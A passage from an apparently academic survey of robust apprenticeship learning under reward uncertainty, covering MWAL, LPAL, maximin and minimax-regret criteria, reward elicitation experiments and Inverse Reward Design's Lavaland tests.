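2. Find the best policy for the current weights. This is an ordinary planning problem, because the weights define a known reward.
3. Compute that policy's feature totals, μ.
4. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power g_i, where

$$g_i=\frac{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i-\mu_{E,i})+2}{4},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}} .$$

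5. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and return to step 2, for T rounds in all.

The formula for g_i only rescales the gain to between 0 and 1. Since β is less than 1, a feature on which the latest policy does well compared with the demonstrator loses weight relative to one on which it does badly, so the latter counts more in choosing the next policy. The apprentice's final policy is to pick one of the T policies with equal probability at the start of each run.

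For example, suppose there are two features, speed and safety, and two policies, Brisk and Careful. Brisk beats the demonstrator by 4 on speed and 1 on safety, and Careful beats it by 1 on speed and 4 on safety. With equal weights the two policies tie. If the algorithm picks Brisk first, the weight shifts towards safety, Careful becomes the best reply, and the weight then shifts back. Over many rounds each policy appears about half the time, and the mixture gains 2.5 on both features, which is the value of this game.

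The guarantee rests on two facts. Each round's policy is a best reply to that round's weights w_t, and by the minimax theorem a best reply to any weights has a margin of at least v*. And multiplicative weights has a known property as a method of repeated play: over T rounds, the adversary who uses it does almost as well as with the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. With μ_t for the totals of round t's policy, this gives

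$$v^*\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_E)\;\le\;\min_{w}\,w\cdot\bigl(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\bigr)+O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln k}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}\right).$$

So with enough rounds and enough demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\psi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_E)+v^*-\varepsilon$$

under the true reward. Unlike the guarantee for feature matching, this one puts no ceiling on the apprentice's return.

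MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows as ln k/((1 − γ)²ε²), while the projection method's bound has an additional factor of k. Going from 8 features to 64 doubles MWAL's bound and multiplies the projection method's by more than eight. Each round takes about the same amount of computation in both methods. Syed and Schapire believe that the projection method needs no more demonstrations than MWAL does.

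The guarantee also assumes that the features describe the reward accurately. If the best weighted sum of features misses the true reward by up to ε_R in some state, the bound on the apprentice's return loosens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step loosens the bound by 2 units of return.

The scale of the features also matters when the value is positive. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, asks whether an apprentice would drive faster if the designer measured speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. In the example with Brisk and Careful, it would drive more slowly, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The new unit multiplies the gains on speed by about 1.6, to 6.4 for Brisk and 1.6 for Careful. Safety then has the smaller gain at the old mixture, so the apprentice raises it by choosing Careful more often. The two gains are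 now equal when Brisk has a probability of 31%, down from 50%.

### The driving results

Syed and Schapire simulated a three-lane highway with random traffic and used three features to describe the driving. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three speeds. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. One demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other, the "bad" demonstrator, drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

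| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
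| MWAL without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both demonstrators exactly. MWAL halved the fast demonstrator's collisions, and it eliminated the bad demonstrator's collisions and off-road driving altogether.

With the bad demonstrator, the improvement comes from the criterion itself. If the simulator makes ten steps per second, as Abbeel and Ng's did, driving at medium speed without accidents beats this demonstrator by about 0.25 per step on speed, 0.11 on collisions and 0.4 on staying on the road. The collision gain is the smallest, and no policy can increase it because the collision rate is already zero. The apprentice is therefore ahead by at least about 0.11 per step under every allowed weighting. It can ignore almost everything the demonstrator did, and it ends up behaving the same way as an apprentice that had no demonstrator.

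With the fast demonstrator, Syed explains that MWAL does not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the true weights might all be on speed, and then any slower policy would do worse than the demonstrator. But the same reasoning implies that the value of the game is zero, since no policy can beat the demonstrator on speed. Copying the demonstrator, at 1.1 collisions per second, is therefore also optimal. Demonstrator-relative maximin permits the drop to 0.5 but does not require it. The drop comes from how the algorithm chooses among tied solutions.

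The run without a demonstrator uses absolute maximin. Its result looks sensible but depends on how the designer coded speed. At medium speed without accidents, the three features average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5 per step, so the lowest is 0.5. Fast driving with 0.5 collisions per second averages 1, 0.475 and 0.5, so its lowest is slightly worse, at 0.475. Subtracting 1/2 from the speed feature everywhere makes the three speeds count as 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The lowest average at medium speed then falls to 0.25, while that of fast driving stays at 0.475. Absolute maximin would now favor fast driving despite the collisions, although the change only adds a constant to one candidate reward. In the two runs with a demonstrator, the subtraction cancels. Under the original coding, driving slowly without accidents would also have a lowest average of 0.5, so the choice of medium speed again depends on how a tie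 was broken.

All of MWAL's gains depend on the designer's knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. The demonstrations did not supply that knowledge, and the bad demonstrator's runs suggested the opposite. If someone wanted a car that hits others, as in Abbeel and Ng's nasty style, MWAL with these features would learn to avoid collisions, and copying the demonstrator would work better.

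Syed describes two extremes. With a single feature, the reward is known up to scale, and the apprentice finds an optimal policy. If the designer gives every state its own feature and the negative of that feature, the possible rewards include every reward function up to scale, and the apprentice has to copy the demonstrator.

### When the sign of every feature is unknown

Syed and Schapire's coding can represent complete ignorance of the signs of the reward weights. The designer lists each feature f_i twice, as f_i and as −f_i, and adds a feature that is always zero. If the adversary puts weight a_i on f_i and b_i on −f_i, the net weight on f_i is u_i = a_i − b_i, which can be positive or negative. The reward set then contains every vector u whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. The three criteria become simple geometric rules over this set.

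In what follows, μ(π) holds the totals of the original k features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all totals that some policy or mixture can achieve. Under absolute maximin, the adversary puts all the weight on the feature with the largest absolute total and gives it the opposite sign:

$$\min_{u}\;u\cdot\mu(\pi)=-\max_i|\mu_i(\pi)| .$$

The apprentice therefore chooses the policy whose largest absolute feature total is closest to zero, and where zero lies depends only on how the designer coded the features. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, note the equivalent result for weights in a Euclidean ball, where the solution is the policy whose totals have the smallest Euclidean length. If each feature marks one location, the totals of any policy have a fixed sum, so the shortest vector is the most even one. A parcel robot that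 followed this rule would spread its time as evenly as it could over the building.

Demonstrator-relative maximin has the same form with the demonstrator's totals as the origin:

$$\min_{u}\;u\cdot\bigl(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\bigr)=-\max_i|\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_{E,i}| .$$

The highest possible worst-case margin is zero, and a policy reaches it only by matching the demonstrator on every feature, so maximizing it is again feature matching, with a different measure of distance.

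For minimax regret, the rival policy can have any achievable totals m, so the largest regret is

$$\max_{u}\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\;u\cdot\bigl(m-\mu(\pi)\bigr)=\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\max_i|m_i-\mu_i(\pi)| .$$

The apprentice looks for the centre of the achievable totals, the point in $\mathcal{M}$ whose greatest distance to any other point in $\mathcal{M}$ is smallest. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) uses a similar central point in a more general optimization problem. It distinguishes this point from the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the smallest ball that encloses a set, which can lie outside the set even when the set is convex. The apprentice needs a point inside $\mathcal{M}$ because it has to choose totals that some policy can achieve. The greatest distance is easy to find with this measure because it depends only on the highest and lowest achievable total of each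 feature, which can be computed by solving 2k ordinary planning problems.

An example with two features shows how much the three solutions can differ. Suppose one feature is 1 when the car is in the right lane, the other is 1 when it keeps a long gap to the car ahead, and each is 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, each feature's discounted total ranges from 0 to 10. The car can follow three policies or mix them. Lane has totals (6, 0), Gap has (0, 6) and Both has (10, 10). The demonstrator follows Lane, and the designer does not know whether either feature is good or bad.

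| Choice | Feature totals | Lowest return | Lowest margin over the demonstrator | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Lane, half Gap | (3, 3) | **−3** | −3 | 7 |
| Lane | (6, 0) | −6 | **0** | 10 |
| 36% Lane, 36% Gap, 29% Both | (5, 5) | −5 | −5 | **5** |
| Both | (10, 10) | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Absolute maximin picks (3, 3), the achievable point nearest the origin. Demonstrator-relative maximin picks Lane, and minimax regret picks (5, 5), since each total ranges from 0 to 10. If the designer instead codes each feature as 0 when it holds and −1 when it doesn't, all totals fall by 10. The policy Both then has totals (0, 0) and becomes the absolute maximin choice, although it was the worst of the four rows under the original coding. The other two criteria pick the same policies as before, because the distances between policies don't change.

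If the designer knows that both features are good, all three criteria select Both, because it has the highest total on each feature, beats the demonstrator by at least 4 and has no regret under any allowed weights.

Without the signs, none of the three answers is very attractive. The point nearest the origin depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. The centre avoids that problem, but its largest regret is half the range of the totals, and adding a policy that extends the range can move the centre. Savage held that minimax regret is appealing only when its largest regret is small, so by his test the centre is a weak recommendation. Copying is the only answer that uses the demonstration, so it is the natural choice if there is reason to trust the demonstrator.

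A designer who knows most of the signs can pair only the doubtful features with their negatives. Syed proves that the apprentice must then match the demonstrator's total on each paired feature. A gain on f_i is an equal loss on −f_i, so any difference would make the worst margin negative, while the value of the game is at least zero. With even one paired feature, the worst margin can therefore never be above zero, so copying the demonstrator in full is always optimal. The apprentice may still improve on the features whose signs are known, as MWAL did with the fast demonstrator, but improvement is no longer guaranteed.

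### Solving the game as one linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a way to solve the same game in a single step. Their algorithm, LPAL, describes a policy by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Feature totals are linear in these numbers, so the problem becomes a linear program:

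$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,B}\quad & B\\
\text{subject to}\quad & B\le \sum_{s,a}\varphi_i(s)\,x(s,a)-\mu_{E,i} \quad\text{for every feature } i,\\
& \sum_a x(s,a)=\alpha(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}x(s',a)\,P(s\mid s',a)\quad\text{for every state } s,\\
& x(s,a)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. The first constraint keeps B no higher than the smallest gain on any feature, so the program maximizes that smallest gain. The second requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Every x that satisfies the last two constraints corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

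This form makes the proof that v* is nonnegative much shorter. The program ranges over every policy that chooses its action based only on the current state, including those that randomize at each step, so it includes the demonstrator's own policy, which gives B = 0. LPAL also returns one such policy instead of a lottery over many. MWAL can do the same by averaging the occupancy measures of its T policies, which leaves the feature totals unchanged.

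LPAL was much faster than MWAL in tests by Syed and colleagues. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the demonstrator's return, compared with 1,402 seconds for the quicker of two standard versions of MWAL. But LPAL needs all the transition probabilities written out, and it handles ties badly. The same study used three demonstrators in a driving simulator, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the others, so the value of the game is zero in each case. The table gives average returns over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors.

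| Demonstrator is best at | Demonstrator | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms have the same guarantee, and both beat the demonstrators on average, but MWAL does so by a wider margin. LPAL only maximizes the smallest gain, so the solver can return any policy that achieves this. Syed suspects that MWAL does better because it tends towards a lexicographic solution, which maximizes the smallest gain, then the second smallest, and so on. He proves that it converges to such a solution under certain conditions, but offers this only as a possible explanation of the driving results. If he is right, much of MWAL's practical advantage over a poor demonstrator comes from raising the gains other than the smallest, which the maximin objective does not include.

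### Later algorithms

Later work mostly made these methods faster or reduced the information they require. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognized the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to minimize a convex function over a set without projecting onto it. They added steps that remove weight from policies the mixture no longer needs. The number of rounds then grows only as log(1/ε), whereas methods like MWAL cannot do better than 1/ε². The faster rate applies to matching the demonstrator's totals, so it speeds up copying but not the search for a better policy.

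MWAL and the projection method both solve a complete planning problem in every round. Shani and colleagues avoid this by updating the policy and the adversary's reward together, one small step at a time, while the apprentice explores an environment whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. Small updates also suit neural networks, which later versions of the game use for both players.

Syed and Schapire had sketched another approach to unknown transitions. Their apprentice estimates the transition probabilities from the demonstrator's runs and assumes that any action the demonstrator rarely took leads to a dead state. This is safe but restrictive, since the apprentice can improve only by recombining actions it has often seen.

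Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a guess at the whole reward function and add a term to the objective that keeps the adversary's reward close to that guess. They also allow for suboptimal demonstrators. If the added term has zero weight, their problem reduces to an earlier form of the game. A designer with a rough idea of the right trade-off can use it as the guess, whereas Syed and Schapire's designer could state only the signs. However, the apprentice no longer guards equally against every reward in the set, so a bad guess can leave it exposed to rewards far from that guess.

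## Reward elicitation: maximin and minimax regret compared directly

Syed and Schapire's apprentice receives its reward set once and plans with it. When a user is available, the apprentice can also ask a question about the reward, use the answer to shrink the set, and plan again. In work first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier compared absolute maximin with minimax regret in this kind of loop, testing both on the same problems with the same hidden reward. Their experiments had no demonstrator, so they did not test demonstrator-relative maximin.

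The reward set is a polytope, the set of all rewards that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities can come from an expert's initial bounds, the user's answers, or observed behaviour that the observer assumes is optimal.

### Computing the two policies

The reward r(s, a) here depends on both the state and the action, and f(s, a) is the policy's occupancy measure, which LPAL also uses. A policy's return is r · f, the sum of r(s, a)f(s, a) over all states and actions.

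Absolute maximin needs only linear programs. Regan and Boutilier used a variant of an algorithm by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in which one linear program chooses a policy and another finds the worst reward for it. The problem is even simpler when each reward entry has its own independent bounds, as in all of Regan and Boutilier's experiments. Occupancies are never negative, so the worst reward for any policy sets every entry to its lower bound. Maximin then requires solving just one ordinary planning problem with those lowest rewards, and the upper bounds have no effect on the apprentice's choice.

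Minimax regret uses both bounds. If the rival policy has occupancies g, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds, the adversary sets a reward to u where the rival goes more often than the apprentice and to l where it goes less often:

$$\max_{r}\; r\cdot(g-f)=\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[u(s,a)\,\bigl(g(s,a)-f(s,a)\bigr)^{+}-l(s,a)\,\bigl(f(s,a)-g(s,a)\bigr)^{+}\Bigr],$$

where x⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The adversary must also choose g to make this sum as large as possible. The sum is a convex function of g, and maximizing a convex function is difficult because it can have many local maxima.

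Regan and Boutilier's algorithm alternates between an easy problem and a hard one:

1. The master problem is a linear program. It finds the policy f with the smallest maximum regret δ, counting only the pairs of rewards and rival policies found so far.
2. The search problem takes f as fixed and finds the reward and rival policy that give it the largest regret.
3. If this regret equals δ, the policy is a solution. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new pair to the list and returns to step 1.

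In the original table, Stay returns 2 under both rewards, and Shortcut returns 10 under r₁ and 0 under r₂. If the algorithm starts with Stay, the search finds a regret of 8 under r₁. The master problem's solution is then Shortcut, for which the search finds a regret of 2 under r₂. With both pairs on the list, the solution is 80% Shortcut and 20% Stay, with δ = 1.6. The search finds no regret above 1.6, so the algorithm stops.

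The master problem's δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret because the adversary has only a few options there. The search result is an upper bound because it is the maximum regret of an actual policy. The gap between the two bounds therefore shows how far an unfinished calculation could be from the answer. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, this gap shrank quickly at first, which is useful when a user is waiting.

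The search is expensive because r and g are both unknown and the objective multiplies them. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. V(s) is the rival's return from s, and Q(s, a) is its return if it first takes a. With a large constant M, the constraints

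$$Q(s,a)\;\le\;V(s)\;\le\;Q(s,a)+M\,\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr)$$

make V(s) equal Q(s, a) for the action the rival takes, and the first inequality ensures that no other action is better. If I(s, a) can take fractional values, the search becomes an ordinary linear program. In random tests, this shortcut changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10% on average. But the shortcut can miss the worst reward, so it gives only a lower bound on minimax regret.

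### Why stage-by-stage planning fails

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary planning problem backwards, one stage at a time. Solving for minimax regret this way would let the adversary choose a new reward at every stage, although the user has only one.

Suppose the robot must cross the same freshly mopped corridor twice. A wet crossing saves time, which makes it worth 1 more than a dry one, but it incurs a penalty that is either 0 both times or 2 both times. If the robot crosses wet once and dry once, its regret is 1 whichever penalty is right. Two wet crossings have a regret of 2 if the penalty is 2, and two dry crossings have a regret of 2 if it is 0. The robot should therefore choose one of each. A stage-by-stage calculation gives every crossing, wet or dry, a worst-case regret of 1, so all three plans total 2 and the calculation can't identify the best one.

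The difficulty comes from the link between the stages. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* gives a version of dynamic programming for regret and shows that it is exact when the uncertainties are independent. In apprenticeship learning they usually are not, because the same few feature weights determine the reward everywhere.

### How hard the regret calculation is

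*Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard when only the rewards are uncertain. *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009) shows that even finding the maximum regret of one given policy can be hard.

His proof encodes the known hard problem of deciding whether some list x of zeros and ones satisfies a set of linear inequalities Hx ≤ t. In the decision process, a safe action always returns −1. The alternative leads to states where the agent chooses between two actions with rewards −xᵢ and xᵢ − 1, where xᵢ is between 0 and 1. The better of the two rewards is 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and negative otherwise, so the best return is 0 only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. If the reward set also requires Hx ≤ t, the safe action has a maximum regret of 1 exactly when the original problem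 has a solution.

The inequalities in this proof link the rewards of different states, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard when each state's reward is bounded independently. But linked rewards are common in apprenticeship learning.

Xu also identifies two easier cases. If the reward set has few corners, one linear program is enough, because a policy's largest regret always occurs at a corner. This case includes a finite list of candidate rewards, such as samples from a Bayesian posterior. A linear program is also enough if only a few policies are worth considering.

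A finite list does not help in the same way when the transition probabilities vary. Lutz and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a minimax regret policy for a finite set of decision processes is NP-hard. Their proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a decision process, and a policy has zero regret in all of them only if it satisfies the whole formula. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that minimizing regret is also NP-hard when the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest.

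### Replacing the search with a list of policies

The adversary's rival policy is always optimal for some reward in the set. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call any such policy nondominated and use these policies to avoid the mixed-integer search. Given a list of all nondominated policies, their algorithm solves one small linear program per policy to find the reward under which that policy most outperforms the apprentice's. On random problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method.

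The algorithm first builds the list of nondominated policies. It starts with one and changes a single action in a single state. A linear program then checks whether, under some reward, the changed policy would beat every policy on the list. If so, the algorithm computes the best policy for that reward and adds it. The list is complete when no single change to any policy on it passes this test.

The length of the list depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. Raising the number of states from 4 to 64 increased the average length only from about 3 to 11 when the reward depended on two features of the state. More reward parameters had a much larger effect in problems with 64 states:

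| Reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often enough. If it contains a policy within ε of the best for every possible reward, the policy computed from it has a maximum regret within 2ε of the smallest possible. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the average error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) builds on this method but finds the policies without the linear programs.

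### Choosing a question

In the 2009 experiments, each yes-or-no question asks whether a reward entry is above the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier tested two rules for choosing the entry. The first, "halve largest gap", picks the entry with the widest interval. The second, "current solution", multiplies each entry's interval width by how often a policy visits the entry, and picks the entry with the largest product. This rule uses visits by both the apprentice's policy and the adversary's rival policy under minimax regret, but only visits by the apprentice's policy under maximin.

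A two-action example from Xu shows why this matters. The first action has a reward between 0 and 3, and the second has a reward between 1 and 2. Maximin picks the second because its lower bound is higher. Minimax regret picks each with probability one half, which gives a maximum regret of 1.

Under maximin, the current-solution rule has the apprentice ask the user whether the second action's reward is at least 1.5. Neither answer can change the policy, since the second action's lower bound stays at 1 or above and the first's stays at 0. Every later question is also about the second action, so the apprentice won't find out even if the user values the first action at 3.

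Under minimax regret, the rule selects the question "Is the first reward at least 1.5?" Either answer lowers the smallest achievable maximum regret from 1 to 0.4, while after the maximin question it is still about 0.86.

In a problem with many states, a maximin apprentice doesn't necessarily get stuck like this. A yes answer can make a state more attractive and draw the policy towards it, which leads to new questions. But with independent bounds, a no answer can never change the maximin policy, because it only lowers an upper bound.

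### The experiments

Regan and Boutilier first generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 reward entries. They combined each criterion with each question rule, giving four procedures. After every answer, they measured the policy's worst-case return and maximum regret over the rewards still possible, and its true regret under the hidden reward.

Minimax regret with the current-solution rule reduced maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward entry. At that point the policy is optimal under every reward that remains possible. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but the apprentice needed the remaining questions to prove it.

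Most of the uncertainty about the reward remained at the end, when the total length of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. With minimax regret and the halve-largest-gap rule, it fell to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. Under the current-solution rule, the apprentice asked nothing about most entries and up to eight questions about a few important ones. An apprentice can therefore find the right policy without learning most of the reward.

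The second problem was to allocate three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed, with 90 states, 10 actions and 900 reward entries. Answering a question can take a lot of computation because a server may have to run a long optimization and simulation to find the value of an allocation. With regret-guided questions, both maximum and true regret were close to zero after 200 questions. These questions covered an average of 106.5 distinct entries, or 12% of the total, while maximin-guided questions covered 68%. Regan and Boutilier used the linear shortcut here, so the maximum regret could be higher than reported, but true regret does not depend on finding the worst reward.

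In both problems, minimax regret with the current-solution rule did better than maximin on all three measures. On the random problems, it had a better worst-case return in all but the earliest stages, even though maximin optimizes that measure.

### Better questions or better policies?

For any given reward set, the maximin policy has the highest worst-case return by definition, so the regret procedure can lead on this measure only because its questions produced a different reward set. It makes sense that maximin led at first, since both procedures start with the same set and their questions need time to make a difference.

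If the aim is a high worst-case return, the apprentice could use regret to choose its questions and then follow the maximin policy for the rewards that remain. Regan and Boutilier did not test this combination. But if the apprentice asked the same questions as the regret procedure, its worst-case return would be at least as high as the minimax regret policy's at every stage. Once maximum regret reached zero, the two policies would have the same worst-case return, because a policy with zero maximum regret has the highest possible return under every remaining reward.

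The runs with the halve-largest-gap rule help separate the effect of the policies from the effect of the questions. The rule depends only on the widths of the intervals, so the questions are the same under both criteria, and so is the reward set after each answer. By definition, the maximin policy does at least as well on worst-case return and the minimax regret policy does at least as well on maximum regret, so only true regret can show which policy is better for the user.

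Regan and Boutilier report that minimax regret policies beat maximin policies by a wide margin on this measure. Their result is for the experiment as a whole, not specifically for the runs with identical questions. To the extent that it also holds for those runs, the policies themselves were better, not only the questions. That advantage would be easy to explain, because a maximin apprentice avoids any action with a low lower bound, even when the action is probably good. The true reward in these problems could lie anywhere in its interval, so planning for the lower bounds was usually too pessimistic.

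Two of the procedures used minimax regret, so comparing them shows more clearly how the choice of questions matters. The current-solution rule reduced regret faster than halving the largest gap, even though it removed far less uncertainty. It did better because it compares the apprentice's policy with a rival policy, and a question is useful only if the answer could affect which of them is better. Maximin produces no rival policy, so it gives less guidance about what to ask.

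### Elicitation after 2009

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) combines the list of nondominated policies with questions about the reward. Each answer shrinks the reward set, so some policies on the list are no longer optimal under any remaining reward. The algorithm replaces them with new ones that improve the approximation.

The test case was a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give a prompt or call a caregiver. Stronger prompts are more likely to work but more intrusive, and a caregiver has to say how to weigh intrusiveness against delay. The simulated task had 14 steps and 12 reward parameters. Using a list that changed during questioning cut the upper bound on regret to 20% of its initial level after about 12 questions and found the optimal policy after about 60.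 Using a fixed list took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and then stalled at about 18%.

Other work changed the questions. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed questions for rewards that are sums of separate parts. These would suit the server problem, where two servers with four resource levels and three demand levels have only 24 utility values in total. The 2009 experiment instead put independent bounds on 900 entries. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini have a tutor compare sequences of rewards, so the tutor doesn't have to judge numbers.

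People find numerical questions hard to answer. Regan and Boutilier suggest replacing them with a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, but *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong evidence that people's choices between gambles can systematically depart from expected utility. A distorted answer could remove the true reward from the set, and the apprentice might then reach zero maximum regret with a policy that is bad for the user. The 2009 experiments did not test this risk because their simulated users always answered correctly.

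### From bounds to demonstrations

Independent bounds on reward entries also differ from what a demonstration provides. They allow any combination of values within the intervals, so the penalty for a wet tile could be high in one corridor and zero in the next. They also fix the scale and zero point of the rewards, which demonstrations can't do. A demonstration constrains the rewards of many states together, because it indicates that one course of action is at least as good as others.

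If the apprentice has seen an optimal demonstrator's whole policy, the resulting constraints on the reward are linear, and Regan and Boutilier's method can use them directly. But the apprentice can then copy the demonstrator, so the method is more useful when the demonstrations cover only some states or when other evidence about the reward is available.

*An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) tested a form of advice closer to partial demonstrations. A simulated user named the best action in one state at a time, and the apprentice then computed a new minimax regret policy. The 50 simulations used random problems with 20 to 50 states, where two thirds of the states had an unknown reward between −1,000 and 1,000.

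Bound questions quickly reduced maximum regret over the remaining rewards, while advice about actions did not. Under the user's actual reward, however, advice did better, and a few pieces of it brought the policy much closer to the best one. Bounds help the apprentice prove that its policy is good, but advice can improve the policy even without that proof. A high maximum regret after a few demonstrations may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the apprentice will do for its user.

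In this experiment, maximum regret was higher with advice than without it. Advice can only remove rewards from the set, which can't increase the smallest achievable maximum regret, so the increase must come from how Benavent and Zanuttini computed or measured regret. They measured maximum regret as if the task were equally likely to start in any state, but measured regret under the user's reward from a single starting state.

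The choice of states also mattered. Fewer than 10 pieces of advice, each chosen after the apprentice had updated its policy, worked better on average than 17 pieces given all at once.

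## Unknown terrain and the choice of a reference point

People who write a reward function by hand usually test it in a few environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. The reward can still be wrong about terrain that those environments lacked. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, much as an apprentice treats a demonstration. The robot infers which rewards the designer might have meant and plans for the worst of them. This method requires choosing a reference point, and that choice determines what the robot does when it is unsure.

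### A written reward as evidence

Call the designer's true weights w* and the weights of the written reward w̃. The robot knows the training environment in which the designer tested w̃, so it can compute φ̃, the feature totals it would collect there by following the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to a high true return in training:

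$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\varphi\bigr).$$

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\varphi\bigr)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the robot from favouring weights just because they give every behaviour in training a high reward.

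Z(w) is hard to compute because each possible written reward requires solving a separate planning problem. One approximation sums over a sample of written rewards. Another sums over routes instead, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

Suppose the training environment has dirt and grass but no lava. Every route there has a lava total of zero, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The robot learns how the designer trades off dirt against grass, but its belief about lava stays at the prior, so it does not conclude that lava is harmless even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

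### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. Under the true reward, the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot followed the written reward literally. The others inferred a distribution over true rewards and planned cautiously. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

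In two simple conditions, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. One condition just added lava to the map. The other gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched throughout training but differed on lava, which one sensor read as grass and the other as the target. The designer could have meant the reward to depend on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors detected.

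Two harder conditions had no lava feature. Each cell produced a reading of 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one condition, the written reward was a linear fit to 1,000 readings from the three known terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the labels.

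The results appear only as bar charts, without exact figures. In the simple conditions, the cautious robots reliably stayed out of lava, and the chart's axis stops at about 0.4, so even the literal robot avoided lava in most runs. A ten-cell route chosen without regard to lava would cross some about 40% of the time if the lava cells were scattered at random, and less often on these maps, where similar cells tend to lie together. In the harder conditions, the axis extends to about 0.8. The cautious robots did nearly as well with the linear fit as in the simple conditions, but every robot did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, while the cautious robots had to reason about uncertainty after the classifier had discarded most of the reading.

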